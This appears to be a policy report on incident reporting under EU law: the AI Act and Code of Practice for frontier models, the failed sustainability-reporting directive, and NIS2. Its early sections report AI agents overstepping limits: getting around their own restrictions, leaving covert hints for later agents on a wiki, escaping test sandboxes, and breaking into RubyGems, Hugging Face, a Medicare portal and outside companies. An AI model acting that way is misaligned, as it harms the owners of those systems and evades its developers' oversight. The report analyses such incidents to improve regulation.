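In the DseWiki case, both the duty to report and the deadline were uncertain. DseWiki is a German wiki for software developers. Between 11 May and 2 July 2026, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used it to store results, exchange links and answers, and leave hints for later agents, according to an investigation by four cybersecurity experts reported in ABC Color, a Paraguayan newspaper. Some tried to get around their own restrictions or exploit security flaws in the site. The experts counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages and attributed them to 3,103 agents.

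In early September, the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI, but Regnier wouldn't say when. The Commission also didn't say which provision the report was filed under, according to *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026). Hennis, who writes for a company that sells AI compliance training, sees no obvious match with the Act's definition of a serious incident, because nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and agents writing on a dormant wiki would be hard to count as serious harm to property.

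Without a date, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported promptly. Hennis cites a Reuters report that the company's leadership knew about the episode for weeks before disclosing it publicly, but OpenAI may have told the Commission earlier. The time it had to report is also unclear. If the attempts to exploit the site amounted to a serious cybersecurity breach, the Code allowed five days after OpenAI knew its models were involved. If they caused serious harm to property, it allowed fifteen. If the episode was neither, there may have been no deadline.

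By contrast, OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, the Commission confirmed. In May, some of OpenAI's systems infiltrated RubyGems, a platform that distributes software packages. RubyGems suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches*. OpenAI said the agents had used the platform only to reach the internet for harmless tasks. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

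OpenAI reported the wiki incident, where the visible damage was slight, but not an intrusion that disrupted a service for days. It may have had good reasons, such as not yet knowing what its agents had done. But a regulator can't learn much from the number of reports if companies can reasonably disagree about which incidents to report.

Many small actions also fit badly into a definition based on one serious event. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) objected that the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems, which a separate part of the Act covers, assumed a single system and a single occurrence. Their example was pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to each other and raised prices without explicit coordination. DseWiki raises the same problem for general-purpose models. The average agent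 made fewer than five edits, and the episode was worrying because thousands of agents were leaving each other information.

### Harm or near miss

Companies that signed the Code must consider near misses when they identify risks and review their Frameworks, but they don't have to file an incident report about one.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends making near-miss reports mandatory and extending the rules to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. The RubyGems incident is a good argument for both changes. It happened two months before the attack on Hugging Face and also involved agents getting out onto the internet. If OpenAI understood at the time what had happened, a report in May would have given the AI Office a reason to ask about the company's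 test environments before July.

Models fail and misbehave constantly in testing, which is partly meant to find such behaviour. A duty to report everything that could have gone wrong would therefore overwhelm a small office and might discourage companies from testing thoroughly. It would be better to list events that a company must report even if they cause no harm. Arnold and Llerena suggest including model theft and loss of control.

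### Broad or narrow triggers

Arnold and Llerena also explain that the state definition is hard to use because a company often can't know whether its model was deceptive, or whether an incident shows greater risk to the public, until somebody has investigated. Reporting is supposed to produce that information, so it makes little sense for the duty to report to depend on already having it.

They propose basing the duty to report on what would most change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, advanced capabilities in biology or cyberattacks, and failures of safety or security. The purpose is right, but "unexpected" is no easier to define than "deceptive". They accept that an agency would need the power to refine the categories by regulation. They also say that the law can require short reports for many events but should limit long, costly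 disclosures to fewer.

OpenAI has suggested a more concrete trigger. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants California to require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. Engineers can check most of this from logs, without deciding what the model intended. This trigger would probably cover the Hugging Face incident, but it might miss DseWiki, which was a public wiki, and it wouldn't cover a model that steals its own developer's secrets. A legislator could include it in a longer list of triggers.

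### A short notice before the full report

Companies often want to finish investigating before they tell anyone. Fischer and Presta report that after one of OpenAI's agents breached the Australian Medicare statistics portal, the company waited a month to inform the government, then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

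A short notice followed by a full report deals with this problem. The Code already works this way, although its initial report is rather demanding for incidents with a two-day deadline. Arnold and Llerena propose a simple notice when rapid reporting would interfere with stopping the incident, followed by a thorough report once the incident is over or when officials ask. They would allow longer deadlines for many events, including some like the attack on Hugging Face.

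That last suggestion is less convincing, because the victim of a cyberattack may still have intruders in its systems, and other companies may have the same software flaw. Five days is a reasonable limit for a notice that contains only the date, the model, the victim and whether the danger is over, and the explanation can follow later.

The full report needs to answer harder questions than most existing forms include. Arnold and Llerena's questions about Hugging Face include how difficult the sandbox was to escape, what the agents' instructions and incentives were, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether it had seen anything similar before. The Code's root cause analysis should cover most of this. But a company can answer only if it has kept the records, and the Code's drafters warn that these may be lost or overwritten before the company becomes aware of the incident. GovAI therefore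 recommends specifying which data developers must preserve. It also wants more reliable ways of attributing agents to their developers, which would have helped with DseWiki, where outsiders had to start from what the agents called themselves.

### Protection for companies that report

A company that reports an incident early gives regulators, journalists and possibly claimants material to use against it, while one that keeps quiet may never be found out. Arnold and Llerena observe that companies that volunteer information face more scrutiny than those that don't. They also warn about rules that make the duty to report depend on a risk assessment. If the law sets no minimum standard for that assessment, a company can avoid the duty by assessing less.

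The Code's statement about wrongdoing helps a little. GovAI would go further and pilot "safe harbor" arrangements, which protect companies that report early and candidly. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies submit some reports anonymously or in combined form. Such reports would suit minor near misses, where officials mainly need to see patterns, but not a serious breach, because officials may have to contact the developer the same day.

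Any protection should cover the act of reporting, not claims for the underlying harm. A regulator could, for example, promise not to fine a company for mistakes in an early notice if it corrects them promptly. Fischer and Presta point out that developers mostly aren't legally responsible when their agents hack somebody, partly because the main American computer crime law requires proof of intent. Since developers already face little legal risk, they don't need broad immunity in exchange for reporting.

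## Carrying a directive into national law: the case of sustainability reporting

The EU writes many reporting duties as directives, which, unlike the AI Act, need national laws to take effect. The 2022 Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive is a well-documented case of this process going wrong. More than half of the member states missed the deadline for passing their laws. The EU then postponed the reporting duties, and in February 2026 it exempted most of the companies that were due to report. Germany still had no national law implementing the directive on 1 December 2026.

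### The 2014 directive and its replacement

The EU first required sustainability reports in a 2014 directive. The directive covered listed companies, banks and insurers with more than 500 employees, which had to describe their policies and risks relating to the environment, staff, human rights and corruption. But each company could choose its reporting framework, and an auditor only had to check that the report existed. An investor comparing two steelmakers' emissions might find different measures in their reports, or no figure at all.

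The 2022 directive extended the duty to all large companies and most smaller listed ones. A company counted as large if it met two of three criteria, which Eubelius' *Omnibus I package* gives as 250 employees, €50 million in turnover and a balance sheet of €25 million. The number of companies covered would have risen from 12,000 to over 50,000, according to illuminem's *EU Commission warns 17 member states over failure to implement CSRD sustainability*.

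The directive also required companies to use common European standards instead of choosing their own framework. Under a rule called "double materiality", a company had to explain both how it affects people and the environment and how sustainability issues affect its business. Mondaq's *Simplification In Action* counts well over 1,000 data points in the standards, though a company could leave out many of them if the topic wasn't material to its business.

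An outside auditor had to give "limited assurance" on the report, which means stating whether anything in it looked wrong. The EU planned to require later "reasonable assurance", the stricter check auditors carry out on financial accounts.

Companies already covered by the 2014 directive were to start reporting with the 2024 financial year, other large companies with 2025, and smaller listed companies with 2026.

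### How transposition works

The EU had little choice but to use a directive, because Article 50, the treaty article on company law, provides only for directives. The text of the 2026 amendments approved by the Council of the EU cites Article 50 along with Article 114. The AI Act is based on Articles 16 and 114, which allow regulations as well as directives.

To transpose a directive, a ministry first works out which national laws it affects. The 2022 directive changed EU rules on accounting, auditing and listed companies, so governments had to amend their national laws in all three areas. They also had to decide questions that the directive left open, such as whether firms other than auditors could check the reports. Parliament then debates and passes a bill with these changes, and the government notifies the Commission, which checks whether the new law covers everything the directive requires.

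National law also sets the penalties for companies. Companies can therefore face sanctions even though the directive itself imposes none, an omission Le Goff (2025) criticises in *The unsuitability of existing regulations to reach sustainable AI*. The German draft included fines and penalty provisions, which were among the parts that needed changing after the 2026 cuts, according to the National Law Review's *Reform of European Sustainability Regulation* (2026).

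The Commission adopted the European standards as a regulation, so no parliament had to copy 1,000 data points into national law. But a company had no duty to use the standards without a national law implementing the directive.

If a government misses the deadline, the Commission can open an infringement procedure. It starts with a letter of formal notice, which gives the government two months to respond. If the Commission isn't satisfied, it can send a reasoned opinion, a formal request to comply. It can then take the government to the Court of Justice of the EU and ask for penalties, according to the law firm Proskauer's *European Commission issues warnings to EU member states who failed to implement*.

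Forcing governments to transpose a directive takes a long time. They had until 17 October 2024 to transpose NIS2, a cybersecurity directive. The Commission sent letters six weeks later and reasoned opinions in May 2025. It referred Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to the Court only in 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU takes four states to court over cybersecurity law failures*. It asked for a lump sum from each country and a daily penalty until transposition is complete. Taxpayers would pay these penalties, not the companies that should have been reporting.

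### Which governments missed the deadline

Governments had until 6 July 2024 to transpose the sustainability directive. On 26 September, the Commission announced letters of formal notice to 17 of the 27 member states. JD Supra's *European Commission calls on 17 Member States to fully transpose Corporate Sustainability* names the 17 as Austria, Belgium, Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Greece, Latvia, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovenia and Spain. Sweden had already received a letter in July asking it to amend its law.

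Czechia, Finland and Romania had passed laws that the Commission considered incomplete, according to Cullen International's *Transposition status of the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive* (2024). Counting national laws therefore overstates how far a directive has taken effect.

Some of the delays lasted years. Austria's upper house was still debating its law in February 2026, and one speaker conceded that it was long overdue and that an infringement case was pending (Austrian Parliament, 2026). The Netherlands still had no law in March 2026. Its draft would apply retroactively from January 2024, and the minister told parliament that he couldn't waive the retroactive effect. According to *Sustainability Omnibus Enters Into Force On March 18, 2026* (Obenhuijsen, 2026), the government planned an additional provision for companies and auditors that had followed the directive voluntarily.

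EU governments often miss transposition deadlines, so the 17 letters over the sustainability directive were not exceptional. In September 2026, the Commission sent letters to 26 governments over gas market rules and to all 27 over industrial pollution, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms*. It was more unusual for the EU to abandon most of the sustainability reporting duty within two years of the deadline.

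### Germany without a law

The German government approved a draft law in July 2024, but the coalition collapsed that November before parliament passed it. The next government presented its own draft in September 2025, according to KPMG's Audit Committee Institute (2026).

Companies in Germany therefore stayed under the old rules, which Germany had written into its Commercial Code to transpose the 2014 directive. A listed manufacturer with 5,000 employees still had to publish a non-financial statement for 2024, but it did not have to use the European standards or have the statement audited. A similar company in France, which had transposed the new directive in December 2023, had to do both. Many large German companies used the European standards anyway, in full or in part, because they had already prepared for them and the old rules let them choose a reporting framework.

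By contrast, the 2014 directive had never covered large, unlisted family-owned companies. Their first reports under the new directive would have been for 2025, but they had no duty to report without a German law, and the EU postponed the start before Germany passed one.

By October 2025, the German employers' association wanted parliament to put the bill on hold. BDA (2025) argued that companies would otherwise have to report once under standards that the EU already considered excessive, and then switch to new ones. It didn't expect the Commission to take Germany to court, because the Commission urgently wanted to rewrite the directive. That was a reasonable prediction. The Commission had weakened its own threat of court action by proposing the rewrite five months after it announced the 17 letters.

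The Bundestag, Germany's parliament, held a hearing on the bill in April 2026. The bill's title still referred to the directive as it stood after its 2025 postponement, according to the *Stellungnahme des Deutschen Gewerkschaftsbundes zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie* (2026) by DGB, the German trade union confederation. The EU had published much larger changes that February, so members of parliament were discussing amendments to reflect them. PwC's *Aktuelle Entwicklungen zur Umsetzung der CSRD in deutsches Recht* warned of a retroactive duty to apply the European standards in full and have the report audited.

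The EU allowed governments to exempt companies that would no longer have to report from 2027, meaning those with no more than 1,000 employees or no more than €450 million in turnover. PwC points out that one proposed amendment would have exempted only companies that met both criteria. A company with 2,000 employees and €300 million in turnover would therefore still have had to report on 2025 and 2026, before becoming exempt in 2027.

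On 1 December 2026, almost two and a half years after the deadline, the Bundestag's *Umsetzung der Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive* (2026) reported that the Greens had questioned the government about the missing law.

### How the EU postponed and cut the duties

On 26 February 2025, the Commission proposed a simplification package called Omnibus I. The first part, known as the Stop-the-Clock Directive, became law that April after Parliament approved it by 531 votes to 69. It gave companies in the second and third waves two more years before their first report.

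The postponement was itself a directive, so governments had to transpose it too, by 31 December 2025 according to Linklaters' *EU CSRD and Omnibus I*. In countries that had transposed the original directive on time, companies needed a second national law to postpone their reporting duties. Germany had not transposed the original, so companies there had no duty to postpone. Liechtenstein, which isn't in the EU but adopts many of its rules, had transposed the original directive by 1 July 2024, so its government has had to draft amendments to adopt the 2026 changes.

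First-wave companies got less relief and had to wait longer for it. In November 2025, the Commission's "Quick Fix" allowed them to omit certain information, such as the expected financial effects of some sustainability risks, until their reports covering 2027. Because the Quick Fix was a regulation, it needed no national laws and could apply retroactively from January 2025.

The second part of Omnibus I narrowed the directive itself. Parliament passed it on 16 December 2025 by 428 votes to 218, with 17 abstentions, and the Council approved it on 24 February 2026. Only companies with both more than 1,000 employees and a turnover above €450 million now have to report, according to the European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)*. The old test required companies to exceed only two of three much lower limits.

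| | 2014 directive | 2022 directive before the cuts | After the 2026 cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | Listed companies, banks and insurers with more than 500 employees | Two of three: 250 employees, €50 million turnover, €25 million balance sheet | More than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million turnover |
| Companies | About 12,000 | Over 50,000 | Probably 10,000 or fewer |
| Content | Company chooses its framework | Common standards with over 1,000 data points | Common standards with over 60% fewer mandatory data points |
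| Audit | Existence of the report | Limited assurance, with a stricter check planned | Limited assurance |

The estimate of 10,000 companies comes from *Omnibus I is finalised* (2026), by the sustainability consultancy Nexio Projects, which says that roughly 80% of companies no longer have to report. The 80% figure is probably too low, because the Commission had given the same percentage for its original proposal, which combined the limit of 1,000 employees with a much lower financial test. Even if only 80% are exempt, the new regime covers fewer companies than the 2014 directive, although each one has to report much more.

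The final text keeps double materiality and the audit but drops the sector-specific standards and the plan for reasonable assurance, according to Arthur Cox's *Omnibus I Directive Published* (2026). It also limits the information that large companies can demand from smaller suppliers. Governments have until 19 March 2027 to transpose these changes, so Germany could now pass a single law covering all three directives. The second wave will first report in 2028, for the 2027 financial year.

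### What explains the retreat

Complexity can't fully explain why governments were late, because they didn't have to transpose the standards. They had also missed the deadline before the EU began to reconsider the directive. The timeline in *By invitation only* (Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues, 2026), a report by the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU, dates Commission president Ursula von der Leyen's first mention of the Omnibus to November 2024. Complexity better explains why companies wanted the rules changed.

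The Commission expects the revised standards to cut mandatory data points by more than 60% and all data points by more than 70%, but each company's reporting costs by only a little over 30%, according to Mondaq's *Revised ESRS And Voluntary Sustainability Reporting Standards Become Final* (2026). These are forecasts, and data points differ greatly in how much work they take, but the gap suggests that much of the cost comes from having a reporting system at all, including the staff, software and audit.

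Late guidance was a problem. The EU published the original standards on 22 December 2023, ten days before the first financial year they covered. Companies had had the adopted text since July, but detailed guidance on applying it came only in May 2024, when they should already have been collecting data. According to XBRL's *Revised ESRS become law*, the revised standards entered into force on 10 November 2026 and apply to financial years starting in January 2027. The notice was again short, at less than two months, although companies had known the adopted text since July and had much less to report.

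National additions, often called "gold-plating", are a weak explanation for Germany's delay, because its bill was supposed to add very little to the directive. Commerzbank, one of the country's largest banks, stated in the parliamentary lobby register in June 2024 that the government intended a one-to-one transposition. Its *Präzisierungen und Anpassungen bei Implementierung der CSRD durch das CSRD-Umsetzungsgesetz* (2024) welcomed this because it would encourage uniform reports across Europe. Other countries may have added more.

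At about the same time, in September 2024, Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness, which the Commission had requested, named sustainability reporting as a major source of regulatory burden. Governments and business groups then pressed for relief, arguing that European companies were losing ground to American and Chinese ones. This pressure explains the timing of the Omnibus better than the cost of the first reports does, because the Commission presented its proposal before most first-wave companies had published their reports.

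There is also good evidence that business had better access to the Commission than other groups. On 6 February 2025, the Commission held a closed roundtable on the Omnibus instead of a public consultation. Kergueno and colleagues found that at least two thirds of the 110 organisations on its list represented business, while only 13 described themselves as non-governmental organisations. Twelve weren't on the EU's lobbying register. Transparency International obtained the list only 17 months later, through a formal request for documents. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found maladministration in November 2025.

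Small companies and their representatives account for less than 4% of the lobbying meetings held since 2024 by the responsible commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis, his staff, and Jörgen Warborn, who led Parliament's work on the package. This is particularly awkward for the Commission, which had presented the package largely as relief for small companies.

However, access doesn't prove that lobbying changed the text. Kergueno and colleagues also quote ExxonMobil's claim that the EU had modified a law "because of our advocacy", but that law was the separate directive on due diligence, which requires companies to deal with harm in their supply chains. A commissioner who already wanted cuts would naturally invite companies that agreed with him. The evidence that the process was one-sided is stronger than the evidence that any particular company determined the result.

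### Whether mandatory reporting changes what companies do

The best studies compare companies that have to report with similar ones that don't. *The Impact of Carbon Disclosure Mandates on Emissions and Financial Operating Performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) examines Britain's 2013 requirement that listed companies publish their greenhouse gas emissions. The companies covered reduced their emissions by about 8% relative to a control group of other European companies, and their gross profit margins didn't change significantly.

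*The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) examines an American rule that required mine owners registered with the stock market regulator to include their safety records in their financial reports. Although those records were already public elsewhere, safety citations at these owners' mines fell by 11% and injuries by 13% compared with mines under other owners, while labour productivity fell by about 0.9%. Managers and investors probably paid more attention to safety once it appeared in reports they read.

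In *Real Effects of a Widespread CSR Reporting Mandate* (2022), Fiechter, Hitz and Lehmann found that companies covered by the EU's 2014 directive increased their social and environmental activities, and began to do so before the reporting duty took effect. The increase was concentrated among companies that had previously done and reported little. But they relied on a commercial provider's ratings, which depend partly on what companies disclose, so better conduct is harder to separate from better reporting than it is with injuries.

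These results support mandatory reporting, but the two clearest come from short lists of countable facts and are much weaker evidence for a report with over 1,000 data points. The 2022 directive has been in force for too short a time, and in too few countries, to settle the question.

### The case for and against the cuts

Defenders of the cuts have a good argument about cost. *Weniger CSRD, bessere ESG-Informationen*, an opinion piece from Haufe, points out that someone must collect, document, control and possibly audit every additional figure every year. A company's first report also creates expectations that are hard to reverse. The piece adds that banks, investors and customers ask for information in their own formats, so a long mandatory report rarely gives any of them everything they need.

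That last point can also be an argument for a common report. If every bank sends its own questionnaire, one shared report could save companies work, provided the banks accept it. A company released from the directive may still receive the questionnaires.

The German trade unions wanted the duty to cover more companies. DGB (2026) also warned against treating the EU's simplified voluntary standard as the benchmark for what companies released from the duty should disclose. Their concern is reasonable, because under a voluntary standard a company with a poor record can choose not to report.

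The reduction in data points is easier to defend than the reduction in companies. Shorter standards require less from companies while still allowing comparisons between them, and the research suggests that a few good figures can be enough to change behaviour. Exempting some 80% of companies removes that comparison for most of the economy. The EU could have introduced the shorter standards first and measured what they cost a company with 500 employees before deciding whether to exempt companies of that size.

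### Which lessons apply to frontier AI

The AI Act is a regulation, so developers' duties don't depend on national parliaments. This removes the first cause of failure in sustainability reporting.

But the EU itself can still weaken a reporting duty set by a regulation. The Quick Fix took effect without any national legislation, and so did the Digital Omnibus of July 2026, which postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules. If the Commission and legislators decide that developers report too much, they can remove the duties for all developers at once.

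The argument about cost applies only partly to frontier AI developers. The sustainability directive would have covered tens of thousands of companies, many with no experience of such reports, and they would have passed questions on to their suppliers. Frontier developers are few, and those that train the largest models spend far more on computing than they could plausibly spend on a Model Report. Le Goff notes that AI companies operating in Europe may also have to report the environmental impact of their work under the 2022 directive, but the AI Office couldn't learn from those reports whether a model is dangerous.

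However, one-sided access is more likely when there are few companies, because a commissioner can easily meet every frontier developer in a week but can't meet 50,000 companies. When the Commission next revises developers' duties or the Code, it should publish who attended its meetings and what changes they requested, early enough for outsiders to respond.

Legislators should also avoid fixed start dates that fall before the instructions are published. The EU repeated the mistake it made with the sustainability standards when the Code of Practice came out about three weeks before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began. It would be better for each new duty to start a set period, perhaps six months, after the final form is published. Incident reports could start sooner because they mainly require a few facts that a company should know anyway.

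The studies of mines and carbon emissions suggest that developers' reports should include a few comparable figures, such as the number of times a model escaped its test environment, alongside the long explanations in a Framework. These figures would need common definitions, because otherwise the developer that looks hardest for incidents would appear the least safe.

The German case also suggests that if the EU later shortens developers' reports, it should keep enforcing the existing duty until the new one begins. Once the Commission had announced that it would rewrite the sustainability reporting rules, governments could expect to lose nothing by waiting, and the companies that had reported on time got the least relief.

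## Giving national authorities their part: incident reporting under NIS2 and the AI Act

Developers' duties under the AI Act don't depend on national parliaments, but governments have to appoint the authorities that receive many other reports under the Act, and most were late. Cybersecurity incident reporting in the EU has had similar delays, with the added problem that one attack can require reports under several laws at once.

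### What the AI Act leaves to national governments

The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most AI systems, the products that companies build with those models. If a German company uses an OpenAI model to build software that ranks job applicants, the Commission supervises the model and German authorities supervise the software.

Under the AI Act, each country must name at least two kinds of authority, as the European Parliamentary Research Service explains. A market surveillance authority checks AI systems on the market. A notifying authority approves the private bodies that assess some high-risk systems before sale. Each country also needs a single point of contact for the Act.

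Governments also had to set penalties by the same deadline, 2 August 2025, according to Cullen International's *National implementation of the EU AI Act* (2026). The Act caps the fines, but national law governs how authorities impose them. These penalties don't apply to developers as providers of general-purpose models, because only the Commission can fine them in that role.

Under Article 73 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of each country where it occurred. The provider has 15 days to report, 10 if somebody died, or two if the incident seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. The national authority must then inform the Commission immediately.

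The AI Office therefore depends on national authorities for some of its information about frontier models. If a hospital's diagnostic software fails because of a fault in the model behind it, the software company reports the failure to the national authority where the harm happened, possibly before the model's developer knows about it.

The Commission was supposed to issue guidance on these reports by 2 August 2025, but only published a draft that September. Fernández Ashman and her co-authors criticised the draft for assuming a single system and a single occurrence. This assumption is a particular problem for national authorities because, if the same model causes small failures in ten countries, each authority may see one minor event and none may receive a report that shows the pattern.

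### How many governments named an authority

*Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (2025) found that most member states were behind schedule one week before the August 2025 deadline. Many hadn't announced which authorities they would choose, or hadn't put their choice into law. The available plans mostly gave the notifying role to one central body but divided market surveillance among several authorities. Dividing surveillance makes some sense, because a medical regulator knows more about hospital software than a telecoms regulator does, but it also makes it harder for companies to know where to report.

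By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, the Commission's list had single points of contact for only eight of the 27 countries, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. This probably understates progress, since a government can choose its authorities before it formally notifies the Commission of a contact. Governments were still "actively structuring" their systems in September, according to *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, the ADAPT Centre's database of national authorities.

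The delays mainly affect what officials learn about products that other companies build on frontier models, because the developers' own reports go to the AI Office.

### Incident reporting under NIS2

The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, covers 18 critical sectors, including energy, health and transport. It also covers cloud computing, so it applies to Amazon, Google and Microsoft through their cloud businesses. A developer that only trains models may fall outside it.

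An organisation must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, and a fuller notification, with a first assessment of the damage, within 72 hours of becoming aware. A final report is due within a month of that notification. The reports go to a national authority or the country's computer security incident response team.

NIS2 covers incidents "capable of causing" severe disruption or financial loss as well as those that have already done so, whereas the AI Act's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm. NIS2 shows that EU legislators can write a duty to report incidents before they cause severe harm, and that authorities can work with such a duty.

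But most governments were slow to put the duty into national law. Six weeks after the deadline of 17 October 2024, the European Commission sent letters of formal notice to 23 of the 27 member states. The following May, it sent reasoned opinions to 19 that still hadn't finished.

The Commission took Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to the Court of Justice on 8 July 2026, when they were more than 20 months late in implementing NIS2, according to The Record's *EU takes member states to court over unimplemented cybersecurity law*. Such cases usually take over a year, so a judgment is unlikely before 2027. The Commission normally drops a case if the government completes its law first. It had already proposed amendments to NIS2 in January 2026, according to Cork Safety Alerts' *Ireland Referred to EU Court of Justice Over Delayed Cybersecurity Law*, so these governments may have to change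 their new laws soon after passing them.

During the delay, an energy group with subsidiaries in Belgium and France could have a 24-hour reporting deadline under NIS2 in one country and none in the other. Some differences remain even after full transposition, because NIS2 sets minimum rules and governments may be stricter. The Commission has set detailed EU-wide thresholds for a "significant" incident only for certain digital services, such as cloud computing. In other sectors, a company may have to report a failure in one country but not in another, and the forms and portals may also differ.

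CENTR, an association of national internet domain registries, argues that this problem is exaggerated because one member state, usually the one where a company is established, typically oversees its incident reports under EU law. That is largely true of cloud companies, which are supervised by the country where they have their main establishment, but less true of a group that runs hospitals or power stations through a separate company in each country.

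### One breach under four laws

A company may also have to report the same incident under several EU laws. Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package* describes parallel reporting channels with "similar but not identical" requirements, timelines and templates.

Suppose a bank in Frankfurt has built an AI system that decides who gets a loan. The system runs on the servers of a cloud company whose main establishment is in Ireland. In January 2028, attackers break into these servers, copy the records of 200,000 loan applicants and alter the system so that it rejects people with foreign names. Both companies discover all this at 9:00 on Monday 10 January. At 11:00, the bank classifies the attack as a major incident.

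Banks report cyber incidents under DORA, the EU's regulation on the digital resilience of the financial sector, instead of NIS2. The cloud company reports under NIS2. The bank must also report the stolen data under the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation. It must report the discrimination under the AI Act because credit scoring is a high-risk use and the altered system has breached the applicants' fundamental rights.

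| Law | Who reports to whom | First report | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | The bank to BaFin, the German financial supervisor | 15:00 on 10 January (four hours after classification) | 15:00 on 13 January, then a final report a month later |
| NIS2 | The cloud company to the Irish authorities | 9:00 on 11 January (24 hours) | 9:00 on 13 January, then a final report a month later |
| GDPR | The bank to the data protection authority in Hesse | 9:00 on 13 January (72 hours) | Missing details as they become available |
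| AI Act | The bank to the market surveillance authority, normally the financial supervisor | 25 January (15 days) | Missing details as they become available |

By Thursday afternoon, the two companies must send five reports between them, while their engineers may still be trying to remove the attackers. The cloud company must also tell the bank about the stolen data without undue delay, and the bank may have to inform the applicants. If the system also rejected people in Austria, the bank must send another AI Act report there.

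If the attackers got in by manipulating a systemic-risk model, its developer might have to report to the AI Office under the separate rules for those models. In July 2026, the cloud company's 24-hour deadline would have depended on an Irish law that wasn't complete.

Some of this duplication is useful. BaFin needs to know within hours whether customers can reach their money, while a market surveillance authority needs to know why the system discriminated, which takes longer to establish. But nobody benefits when the bank has to enter the date, the cause and the number of victims on three different forms.

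### The proposal for a single entry point

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed a single EU portal for incident reports as part of its Digital Omnibus, which is separate from the proposal that changed the AI Act. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would run the portal for reports under the GDPR, NIS2, DORA and two other laws, according to Mondaq's *EU Proposes Sweeping Reforms To The GDPR, Cookie Rules, Data Act*. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* gives the principle as "report once, share many".

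The portal would have changed less than that phrase suggests. According to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, the proposal keeps NIS2's existing triggers and deadlines, and the portal would forward each notification to the right national authority. The AI Act isn't among the laws Mondaq lists, but in *Digital omnibus* (2026), the industry association DIGITALEUROPE wanted the portal to cover it too.

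Several governments rejected the idea, saying the system would be too complex and could endanger information systems and national security, according to Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents*. The security concern is reasonable, because a hostile state that broke into a portal full of fresh reports about hospitals and power grids would learn which organisations were in trouble. National portals hold similar information, but the state would have to break into more than one of them to get it all.

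A counter-proposal published on Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's site for official documents, would limit ENISA to running a public website that explains when, where and how to report, and that could send visitors to the national portals. By June 2026, more than a dozen governments, including Germany, France and Spain, supported a version of this. The Council was due to agree its position that month, but Germany and seven other countries asked for more time, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus*.

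On 21 October, the Council agreed to replace the EU portal with one entry point in each country and an EU information point. It also wants to give companies 96 hours instead of 72 to report a data breach, and to require reports only for breaches likely to cause a high risk to people, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). This isn't law yet. Negotiations can start only once Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

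Under the Council's version, the bank in Frankfurt could use one German portal for its DORA and GDPR reports, and the cloud company would use an Irish one. That would help the bank, but a group with subsidiaries in ten countries would still have ten portals, so a common form would probably help the group more than a common website. Legislators should also add AI Act incidents to whatever system they choose before those reports begin, because adding another form later would recreate the problem they are trying to solve.

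### What the 2026 amendment changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed the rules for most high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and for those in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply if the system was already on the market when the rules began. The regulation also gave governments until 2 August 2027 to open a regulatory sandbox, where companies can develop and test AI under official supervision.

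The amendment did not change Article 73 on incident reports. But that article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them don't apply until December 2027, so in practice the duty to report incidents to national authorities is postponed too.

It also moved some supervision from governments to the AI Office. The Office alone now supervises AI systems built by the same company or corporate group as the model they run on. It also supervises AI systems in the very large online platforms and search engines designated under the Digital Services Act. For example, the Office would supervise a hiring tool that OpenAI built on its own model and sold, while Dutch authorities would supervise one that a Dutch company built on the same model.

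Providers of high-risk systems in the first group will send their incident reports to the AI Office. The Office must promptly pass the relevant information to the country where the provider or its representative is based, which may not be the country where the harm occurred. A French authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to act, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

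National authorities remain responsible for some systems even when one company makes both the model and the product. These are systems for critical infrastructure and the courts, certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions, and AI in products such as medical devices. The bank in the example would therefore report to a German authority even if it had trained its own general-purpose model.

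The change brings more of frontier developers' business under one supervisor. An official who reads a Model Report can compare it with incident reports about the developer's products without waiting for a national authority to forward them. The Act also requires that the AI Office have adequate resources for this work.

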